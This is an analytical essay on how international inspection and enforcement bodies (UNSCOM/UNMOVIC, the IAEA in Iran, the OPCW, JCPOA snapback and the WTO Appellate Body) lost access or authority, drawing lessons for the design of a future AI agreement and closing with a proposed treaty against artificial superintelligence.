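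Despite the new rules, Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. UNMOVIC had inherited UNSCOM's archives, which probably did not reassure the Iraqis, and the Council had offered no firm date for ending sanctions. Iraq relented in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. The inspectors then carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, with far better access than UNSCOM had in its last year. They left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion.

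American search teams later found none of the stockpiles cited as a reason for the war. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that the record of both commissions was "looking pretty good". UNSCOM had helped to disarm Iraq despite its compromised teams. But it could no longer convince Iraq that more cooperation would end the sanctions, or Washington that Iraq had little left to hide.

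### Iran and the agency's member states

The IAEA has most of what UNMOVIC's designers wanted. It employs its own inspectors, has decades of experience, and lets states object to inspectors they do not trust. It still lost access to Iran's most important sites, mainly because of what some of its member states did.

In May 2025 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities, which the agency linked to an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the agency's board of 35 states found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

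Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing the pretext for the attack with a biased report. Grossi replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that its contents were not new. His argument about causation is the stronger one, because by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's account Israel had been preparing the attack since November 2024. Grossi had also reported no credible sign of a similar programme still under way. But the timing was very bad for the agency, because the bombing began the day after the finding of non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany, which had proposed the non-compliance resolution with the United States, later used snapback to bring back UN sanctions.

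Iranian officials also accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed, but they have not publicly proven this. Israel had other sources, since its agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran has better evidence for its claim that the agency can't keep its documents confidential. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) is based on a confidential quarterly report that the news agency saw on the day member states received it. Any of those governments could have leaked the report, and it is less sensitive than a list of targets would be. Still, the leak gives Iran little reason to think that what inspectors learn will stay confidential.

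Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation, and the president put the law into force a week later. The remaining inspectors left. Some returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power plant, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran abandoned the agreement after UN sanctions returned and the board passed another critical resolution. Inspections did not stop altogether, but they shrank to a few undamaged sites.

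The war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged nuclear facilities again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September, Iran told the agency that it was "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuous aggression, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In October, Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

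Neither side had moved much by mid-November. According to the Associated Press, the agency's latest report quoted Iran as refusing to discuss a resumption amid "explicit, and public threats" by President Trump to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused the information the agency held. The reward gives anyone who has been inside an Iranian plant, including inspectors, a reason to sell what they saw. But Iran also promised to resume inspections fully once "legal and actual conditions" allowed.

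At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said no technical reason prevented the inspectors from returning, and Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The day before the meeting, Grossi had told reporters he hoped inspections could resume very soon, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti.

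The uranium is the most urgent problem. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. That is enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025, and Iran has not said what happened to it.

Iran's fear of attack conflicts with the agency's duty to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They cancelled, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. If the plant is intact, showing it to inspectors would reveal a target to an agency whose members include a government that has bombed such plants and threatens to do so again. But if Iran has moved the missing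 uranium there to build a weapon, it would also refuse a visit and give the same reason.

Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a bomb programme than it would have been before June 2025, but the uranium is no less dangerous. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. Iran could, for example, account for the uranium in writing before letting anyone see it, though even that would reveal to an attacker whether anything was left to bomb. Only the governments that might attack could remove Iran's fear of attack. Better rules for inspectors would not remove it, and the agency can't make promises on those governments' behalf.

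### Chemical weapons and the power to name a culprit

The dispute over the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began when a majority of its members gave the inspectors a new power despite the protests of the rest. It did not depend on any inspector misusing access.

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states had joined by 2018. Its teams in Syria could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. From 2015 a joint body of the UN and the OPCW worked to identify the attackers. It found the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In November 2017 Russia, which had voted to create the body, vetoed its renewal.

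Britain and ten other states then called a special conference of OPCW members, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they won a vote to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, according to *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's review of that year's events. China, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa were among those that voted against. Because abstentions did not count, the 82 states in favour had 77% of the votes cast and easily passed the required two thirds, although they made up only about 42% of the membership.

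Russia said the conference had exceeded its powers. Speaking for the Russian delegation, Kalamanov (2018) argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that the treaty gave no OPCW body a mandate to assign blame, and that members could add one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. He also said that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was an important part of that power.

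The choice of procedure decided the outcome. The conference can decide most questions by a two-thirds vote, but a treaty amendment of this kind fails if a single member votes against it. If the OPCW needed an amendment to investigate who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, as Russia argued, Syria alone could have blocked it.

The sponsors based their case on Article VIII, which lets the conference make decisions on any matter within the scope of the convention and requires it to review compliance. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision itself, cites that article and a passage of the treaty's verification annex that requires investigators of an alleged attack to report anything they learn that might identify the origin of the weapon. This is a good answer to the claim that attribution was wholly foreign to the treaty, but it doesn't settle the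 matter, because reporting a clue found in a laboratory sample is a much narrower task than setting up a permanent team to name the culprits.

The new team's powers were also more limited than Russia suggested. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) says the team is not a judicial body and can't make final findings that a state has broken the convention. It can't force anyone to hand over evidence. It reports facts, and governments decide what to do about them. Russia was right, though, that naming a culprit could lead to a penalty. In April 2021, after the team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

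No court has ruled on whether the 2018 decision was lawful. The sponsors' reading seems more persuasive, but a state that joined a treaty in which one negative vote could block an amendment had some reason to feel that others had changed the terms without its consent. Russia complained about the decision, but so did Malaysia, which was not among the 24 opponents and called it a "rushed job".

Russia also had less creditable motives. Syria was its ally, and Britain had accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018. On 13 April, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking into its networks. This was more than two months before the vote, so the operation can't have been a reaction to the new mandate. It suggests that a state may spy on an inspectorate that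 it expects to investigate it, whatever the state says about the treaty.

### What the vote did to the OPCW

The dispute soon reached the budget. In October 2018 a draft 2019 budget that would pay for the new work fell one vote short in the OPCW's executive council. It needed the support of 28 of the 41 members and got 27, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. The full conference passed it in November by 99 to 27. The OPCW had never voted on a budget before, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*. At the treaty review that followed, members failed for the first time to agree on a final document (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*).

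The opponents had made decisions slower and more bitter but had not stopped them. Opposition to the budget also shrank, and by the 2021 conference the vote was 102 to 12, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. In 2025 members agreed on a budget by consensus for the first time since 2018, according to *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), an announcement by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. The consensus may overstate the reconciliation, because Russia had lost its seat on the council by then. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat back, with 46 votes, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Its envoy complained to the conference after the vote that a single political bloc now held more than a third of the seats, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

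In Syria the attribution team worked for years without entering the country, because Assad's government would not cooperate. It relied on witnesses, satellite images, laboratory tests and munition remnants that others had collected. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government gave the team full access. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring at least 35 people. It said it had found no concrete information to support the old government's account.

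In May 2026 OPCW inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents at sites that Assad's government had never declared, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). So Assad's government had a motive to keep inspectors away, whatever it thought of their mandate. That month the new authorities announced the arrest of 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, while Russia mocked the renewed investigation, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026).

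The gravest threat to this work now comes from the United States, the largest contributor among the 82 states that voted for the attribution power. By November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) pointed out in October that the American government had also halted separate funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that she had ordered every department to suspend operational work from 1 December while she reviewed the plans for 2027 (RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) has the text of her remarks). Syria's government now wants the inspectors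 there, but they may have to stop destroying the weapons they found for lack of money.

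## How the power to declare a breach becomes disputed

Every agreement with penalties, including any future one on AI, needs somebody to decide whether a party has broken the rules. These agreements differ mainly in who can start a penalty and who can stop it. At the OPCW, for example, investigators can name whoever carried out a chemical attack, but member states decide whether to punish anyone.

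Suppose six governments oversee an agreement. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an innocent state and a 90% chance of recognising a real breach. If any one of them can trigger the penalty, a guilty state almost never escapes, but an innocent state faces a 26% chance of punishment (1 − 0.95^6). If all six must agree, an innocent state is almost never punished, but a guilty one escapes 47% of the time (1 − 0.9^6). The real odds under unanimity are worse, because governments don't judge independently and a single ally of the guilty state can block the penalty.

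In 2003 the United States and Britain got around opposition in the Security Council by relying on a twelve-year-old authorization to use force against Iraq. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a penalty that would take effect automatically unless the Security Council stopped it. World Trade Organization (WTO) members left it to standing judges to decide whether a member had broken the rules.

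### An old permission for a new war

In November 1990, the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized a coalition to use force to free Kuwait and "to restore international peace and security in the area". The Council set no end date for this authorization. When it adopted the ceasefire resolution, Resolution 687, in April 1991, it did not specify whether the ceasefire had ended the authorization or only suspended it.

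The United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire with Iraq had only suspended the authority to use force in Resolution 678. They said the ceasefire depended on Iraq's disarmament, so a "material breach" of Resolution 687 would remove the basis for the ceasefire and revive that authority. They used this argument in January 1993, when they and France bombed Iraq a few days after the whole Council had declared a material breach. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, agreed that they had a mandate. When the United States and Britain used the same argument to bomb Iraq in December 1998, Russia and China condemned the bombing.

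So Council members knew the argument well when they unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it "a final opportunity" to disarm. It added that false declarations and a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, and that it would meet "to consider the situation" if it received a report of one. It also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

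Several governments wanted to be sure they were not voting for a war. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told them that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said a further breach would come back to the Council for discussion. China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the text excluded any automatic use of force. Syria, the only Arab member of the Council, said it had voted yes after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

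Negroponte had also said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions itself. On a close reading, his two statements are consistent. Force would not be automatic because a discussion would come first, but the United States could then act as it chose. A diplomat who heard the word "automaticity" could easily have assumed that the discussion would end in a vote.

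In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution. They gave up on 17 March, lacking the nine votes they needed and facing a promised French veto, and the invasion began three days later. Also on 17 March, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, published a short opinion arguing that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, so the authority in Resolution 678 had revived. He argued that the Council had required only a discussion, and would have said so if it had meant to require another decision.

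In his confidential advice to the prime minister ten days earlier, Goldsmith had been much less sure. He called a second resolution the safest legal course and said only that a "reasonable case" could be made without one. He also noted that Britain and the United States disagreed about who could declare the breach. Britain had always held that this was for the Council to decide, while the Americans thought it was a question of fact that any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed with the Americans.

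The critics had good arguments. The Council gave the 1990 permission to a coalition freeing Kuwait, and the last paragraph of Resolution 687 reserved any further steps needed to implement the ceasefire for the Council itself. It was also hard for the invading states to claim they were enforcing the Council's will when they had just failed to get nine of its fifteen votes. A Dutch official inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. Britain's Iraq Inquiry took no position on legality in its 2016 report, but it called the way ministers had settled on a legal basis "far from satisfactory" and said Britain had undermined the Council's authority.

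The revival argument rested on the same reasoning in 1993 and 2003, but it was far stronger in 1993 because the Council had declared the breach only days before the bombing. In 2003, the invading states declared the breach themselves.

### Sanctions and nothing more

The Council took up Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. That March, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, likened the pressure on Iran to the run-up to the Iraq war. Russia and China agreed to sanctions, but only in a form that nobody could later cite as authorization to use force.

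Earlier sanctions resolutions had often invoked Chapter VII as a whole. In Resolution 1737 on Iran, adopted in December 2006, the Council acted "under Article 41", the article on sanctions, and stressed that any additional measures would require further decisions. It also acted under Article 41 in three later sanctions resolutions. The last of these, in June 2010, added that nothing in the text compelled states to use or threaten force. Because none of these resolutions authorized force, a breach by Iran could not revive any authority under them to use it.

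Russia and China voted for all four. After what they saw as an abuse over Iraq, they became stricter about wording but kept cooperating on sanctions, much as states write more precise treaties with unreliable allies. But they didn't make this caution a general rule. Nine months after the last of these votes, they allowed the Security Council to authorize "all necessary measures" in Libya.

Careful drafting could deny the United States a legal argument for attacking, but it could not stop an attack. The United States and Israel struck Iran in 2025 and 2026 without a mandate from the UN Security Council.

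### How snapback works

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and the Council lifted its sanctions.

Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto, so that Russia or China could not use one to stop the sanctions from returning. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the text of the resolution, and UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) has the deal attached. Together they set out these steps:

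1. A party takes its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers may take another 15, and a three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion. The commission then has up to five days to consider that opinion.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, any "JCPOA participant State" can notify the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
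3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft after 30 days, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight, Greenwich time, unless the Council decides otherwise.

The complaining state can stop the process by reporting that the issue is resolved. Restored sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed while the sanctions were lifted. The whole arrangement, including snapback, would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless a state used snapback before then.

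This gave a single accuser a great deal of power, because it had to state its belief that a breach had occurred but did not have to prove it. Iran's friends would need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States to stop the sanctions from returning against the accuser's wishes. Iran's main protection was its threat, recorded in the resolution, to treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. An accuser would therefore probably lose the agreement it was trying to enforce, which discouraged frivolous complaints but also made snapback useless against small breaches.

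Russia accepted all this in 2015. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the deal contained "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018. In August 2020, with a UN arms embargo on Iran about to expire, it asked the Council to extend the embargo. Only the United States and one other member voted in favour, while two voted against and eleven abstained. Six days later, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020), Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in breach and that all the old sanctions would return in 30 days.

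The obvious objection was that the United States was no longer a participant. The Americans replied that paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 listed the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and that nobody had ever amended the list. This literal reading is not absurd, but the list identified the states that had made the deal. It is hard to justify claiming a right that belongs only to participants after announcing the end of your own participation.

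Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to reject the notification. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said in its *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (2020) that the American letter could not count as a notification. Its ambassador declined to take the matter further in the Council. Britain, France and Germany, three of America's closest allies, called the notification "incapable of having legal effect" in the *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (UK government, 2020).

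Washington declared the sanctions restored in September anyway. The UN did not act on the declaration, other governments largely ignored it, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The penalty was supposed to be automatic, but it still depended on other governments accepting that the state triggering it had the right to do so.

### The European snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism themselves on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. In their letter (E3, 2025), they wrote that they were "each acting individually". That probably helped them legally, since a flaw in one country's standing would not have invalidated the other two notifications. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 instead if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

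On 19 September a Council draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The reversed veto was not needed, because the draft was five votes short. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's deadline by six months, to April 2026, and lost by the same margin. The Russian representative said afterwards, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025).

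The UN Secretariat disagreed with Russia and treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

The arguments against the Europeans in 2025 were largely those Iran had made against the United States in 2020. Iran's UN ambassador, Majid Takht Ravanchi, had said then that even if the United States were still a participant, it could not use snapback, because it was breaking its own obligations, had not gone through the dispute procedure and was acting in bad faith. Russia now called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal, and the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said their notification contravened the dispute procedure. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 required only that a participant give notification of what it believed to be significant non-performance.

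Britain is right about the resolution, in which the Council only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedure. Under the deal itself, however, a notification should describe the accuser's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The three governments had opened the procedure in January 2020, but it never reached a formal conclusion.

China objected that the penalty was unfair. It said the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal, and that "maximum pressure" had left Iran with no choice but to cut back its compliance. France dated Iran's breaches to 2019, the year after the American withdrawal. The deal also recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran could therefore say that it had only done what it had announced in advance, but the deal does not record the other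 parties' agreement to that statement. A party that wants to stop performing under the deal's own terms must first go through the dispute procedure, so Iran needs its own use of the procedure to count for more than the Europeans' use of it.

The Europeans have the better legal case overall. They never left the deal, and the resolution sets a very low threshold for declaring a breach. Russia and China had accepted that threshold, and their real complaint seems to be about what it allowed.

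### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

In the Western view, reviving the sanctions also revived the Council committee that supervises them and a panel of experts that investigates violations. The committee decides by consensus, and two of its members, Russia and China, maintain that it no longer exists.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how this affected the committee's work. The committee held no meetings from late September 2025 to June 2026. It allowed all 13 requests it received to exempt assets from the freeze, but each time Russia and China wrote that they did not consider themselves bound. It did not approve an American update to the sanctions list or the eight experts the UN had proposed for the panel. The committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, but the two governments objected to the drafts, so it had no report to present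 when the Council met in June to hear about its work.

Russia and China could not prevent the meeting, because members can't veto a procedural decision. They forced votes on the agenda in March and June and lost both 11 to 2. Liberia suggested that UN staff report to the Council in the meantime (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

The dispute also held up Security Council business unrelated to Iran. Members allocate the chairs of all the Council's committees together, so their failure to agree on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee left the others unsettled too. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, with each month's Council president filling in as caretaker (The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026)).

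The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed a resolution to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, as the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that because the snapback was illegal, the draft "did not have any legal basis", and that Washington had chosen confrontation by insisting on a vote. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that its expiry had removed the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. He argued that forcing the matter through would damage the Council's unity and hinder diplomacy (China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026)). Two weeks later,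 at the General Assembly's debate on the veto, his deputy, Sun Lei, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations" (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said she was not surprised, because the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. She warned that without them the Council would lose its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Britain accused the two governments of shielding Iran. According to Anadolu, France argued that the snapback had restored the 2010 resolution that created the panel, so the Council had a legal duty to renew the panel.

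Russia's record makes its legal explanation look incomplete. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on North Korea, although it had voted for those sanctions and did not claim they had expired. It was reportedly buying North Korean shells at the time. Iran has supplied Russia with attack drones, and the restored sanctions ban Iranian arms exports, so Russia had a strong interest in keeping investigators away whatever the status of Resolution 2231. China abstained in the North Korea vote, so its veto over Iran is easier to attribute to the snapback dispute, though it buys most of Iran's oil and also has little reason to welcome investigators.

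In practice, the veto ended a panel that had never had any members. The committee survives because it has no fixed term, and the United States said it would now focus on getting the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. Willing governments could form a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. The team could publish its findings, but Iran's partners would dismiss them as the work of Iran's accusers.

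The designers of snapback had protected only the return of sanctions from the veto. The committee still needed Russia's and China's consent for its reports, its list and its experts. Because the panel had an expiry date, the two countries could also veto its renewal, which a permanent body would not have needed.

### Judges whose rulings nobody could block

WTO members had reversed a voting rule in much the same way twenty years earlier. Until 1995, under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if all parties accepted it, so the loser could block it. Since then, rulings have taken effect automatically unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may put tariffs on the loser's goods up to the value of the harm.

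Governments worried that a panel might make a mistake that nobody could now block, so they added the Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Governments also limited its powers. It could review only points of law, had to finish within 90 days, and could not "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in the WTO's agreements.

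The United States came to believe that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate. In a February 2020 report, the US Trade Representative accused its judges of missing the deadline for deciding appeals, reopening questions of fact, treating their own rulings as binding precedent and creating obligations that members had never negotiated. One of the longest disputes was over zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties.

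A country may put an extra duty on goods that a foreign company "dumps", meaning sells abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and makes two sales abroad, one at $90 and one at $110. On average it isn't dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, not as minus $10. It finds $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and charges a duty of 5%.

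The WTO's anti-dumping agreement doesn't mention zeroing, but it requires panels to accept a national authority's reading of the text if that reading is one of several permissible ones. The United States argued that its reading, which allowed zeroing, was permissible. Some panels agreed, but the Appellate Body overruled them. In 2008 it said that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

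Its defenders reply that the agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and that a comparison that throws out half the evidence is hard to call fair. They add that negotiators left many passages vague because they couldn't agree, so judges have to settle what those passages mean when a case depends on them. Members who disliked a ruling could adopt a different interpretation of the text by a three-quarters majority, but they never did. The system was also hardly rigged against the United States, which won the great majority of the cases it brought, as most complainants do.

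The United States had a clear case against the Appellate Body on the deadline and a reasonable one on precedent. Its case on zeroing is harder to judge, and panels disagreed about it. But a government that keeps losing cases is poorly placed to judge whether the court has exceeded its powers, and few other members thought the faults were serious enough to justify shutting down the Appellate Body.

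Other members of the World Trade Organization could not stop the United States from blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, because members appoint its judges by consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving only one of the three needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

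New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, had tried to prevent this by drafting a decision that restated the deadline and the ban on creating new obligations. The Americans rejected it. Restating limits does little to reassure a government that believes they were already ignored, and the Americans pointed out that the original rules contained both limits and that nobody had explained why the judges had felt free to ignore them.

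The loser in a WTO dispute can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. More than two dozen appeals have gone unheard.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, whom they can choose without American consent. The arrangement now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country. Britain and Japan have joined, but the United States and India have not. It has handled very few appeals, but in July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the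 European Union against China over Chinese court orders that kept patent holders from suing abroad. China has therefore accepted outside judges it can't block, at least in trade.

### Where each design gave way

| Design | Who can start the penalty | Who can stop it | What it protects against | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived permission (Iraq, 2003) | Any state willing to fight | Nobody, in practice | A later veto by a friend of the offender | The states that wanted war declared the breach themselves |
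| Snapback (Iran, 2025) | Any one party to the deal | The accuser, or the Council with nine votes and no veto | A veto on restoring the penalty | Two permanent members deny that it happened and block the bodies that would supervise it |
| Standing judges (WTO) | Any member that brings a case and wins | The judges on appeal, or all members together | Accusers who judge their own case, and losers who block the result | One member blocked appointments until no appeal could be heard |

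Snapback and the Appellate Body share a weakness because their designers made the main decision almost impossible to block but left appointments to consensus. An obvious fix would be to let officials stay until their successors arrive, or to fill the posts by majority vote.

Some trade lawyers argued that WTO members already had that second option. On their reading, the organisation's general rules allowed a vote when consensus failed, so the other members could have appointed judges over the American objection. The members never tried this. Many feared that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave the WTO, and the court would have been much less useful to them if the world's largest importer did not accept its rulings.

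## Writing limits into an AI agreement

Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid some of these disputes by stating more precisely what they are delegating. Brazil proposed this for military mandates in November 2011, but the states it most needed to persuade did not want the limits. Its proposal was the first systematic response to the Libya intervention.

### Brazil's proposal after Libya

That September, President Dilma Rousseff had complained to the UN General Assembly that people talked a lot about the responsibility to protect but little about responsibility in protecting. On 9 November Brazil's ambassador, Viotti, presented a paper on "responsibility while protecting" to the Security Council.

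*Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (Benner, 2013) sets out Brazil's main demands. The Security Council would have to exhaust peaceful means and study the likely consequences before it considered force. Each authorisation would carry legal, operational and time limits, and the states using force would have to respect its letter and spirit. The Council would also need better procedures for monitoring how those states interpreted a mandate, and would have to hold them accountable. These demands addressed gaps in Resolution 1973, which had no time limit and no review of the coalition's conduct.

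Brazil's most disputed demand was that the Council go through the UN's three pillars of R2P in strict sequence: a state's duty to protect its own population, other states' duty to help it, and collective action if it manifestly fails. Western governments objected that diplomacy often works because force is available, according to Sustainable Security's *Brazil and the “Responsibility While Protecting” Initiative* (2016), by Kai Michael Kenkel. Brazilian diplomats later softened the demand to "prudential sequencing".

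Welsh explains that a rule allowing force only after every peaceful means has been tried is fairly objective, whereas a rule that lets governments skip peaceful means they think will fail depends on their judgement. But under the strict rule, the Council might have had to wait for the African Union's envoys while Gaddafi's army entered Benghazi.

Other critics said that Brazil was mostly repeating criteria that an international commission had proposed in 2001, or that the initiative was a disguised attempt to restrain Western powers. Benner accepts that the principles were not new, but thinks it mattered that a rising power had adopted them so soon after Libya. India supported the initiative. Russia, which had objected to the Libya intervention more than anyone, privately complained that Brazil had helped R2P recover.

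The Brazilian government held a debate on the idea at UN headquarters in February 2012, but its foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, left office the next year and the campaign faded. The Brazilian government (2014) was still asking for "full regard" for the idea in a speech at the UN. In 2016 Brazil and seven other states asked the General Assembly to state that mandates for force must be clear about their goals, expected duration and monitoring. The draft failed, and at least one Western permanent member opposed it largely because of such passages. Garwood-Gowers had predicted in 2013 that Council members would resist limits on their own freedom to decide.

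When Brazil asked for restrictions on every future mandate, it was asking the states most likely to use force, and it had nothing to offer them in return. The United States and China, by contrast, would be negotiating a single agreement under which each would both send and receive inspectors, so each would have a selfish reason to accept limits.

### The drafting tools

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft that shows what such limits might look like. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit known for arguing that ASI would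 probably kill everyone. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the will to sign anything like it. A version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

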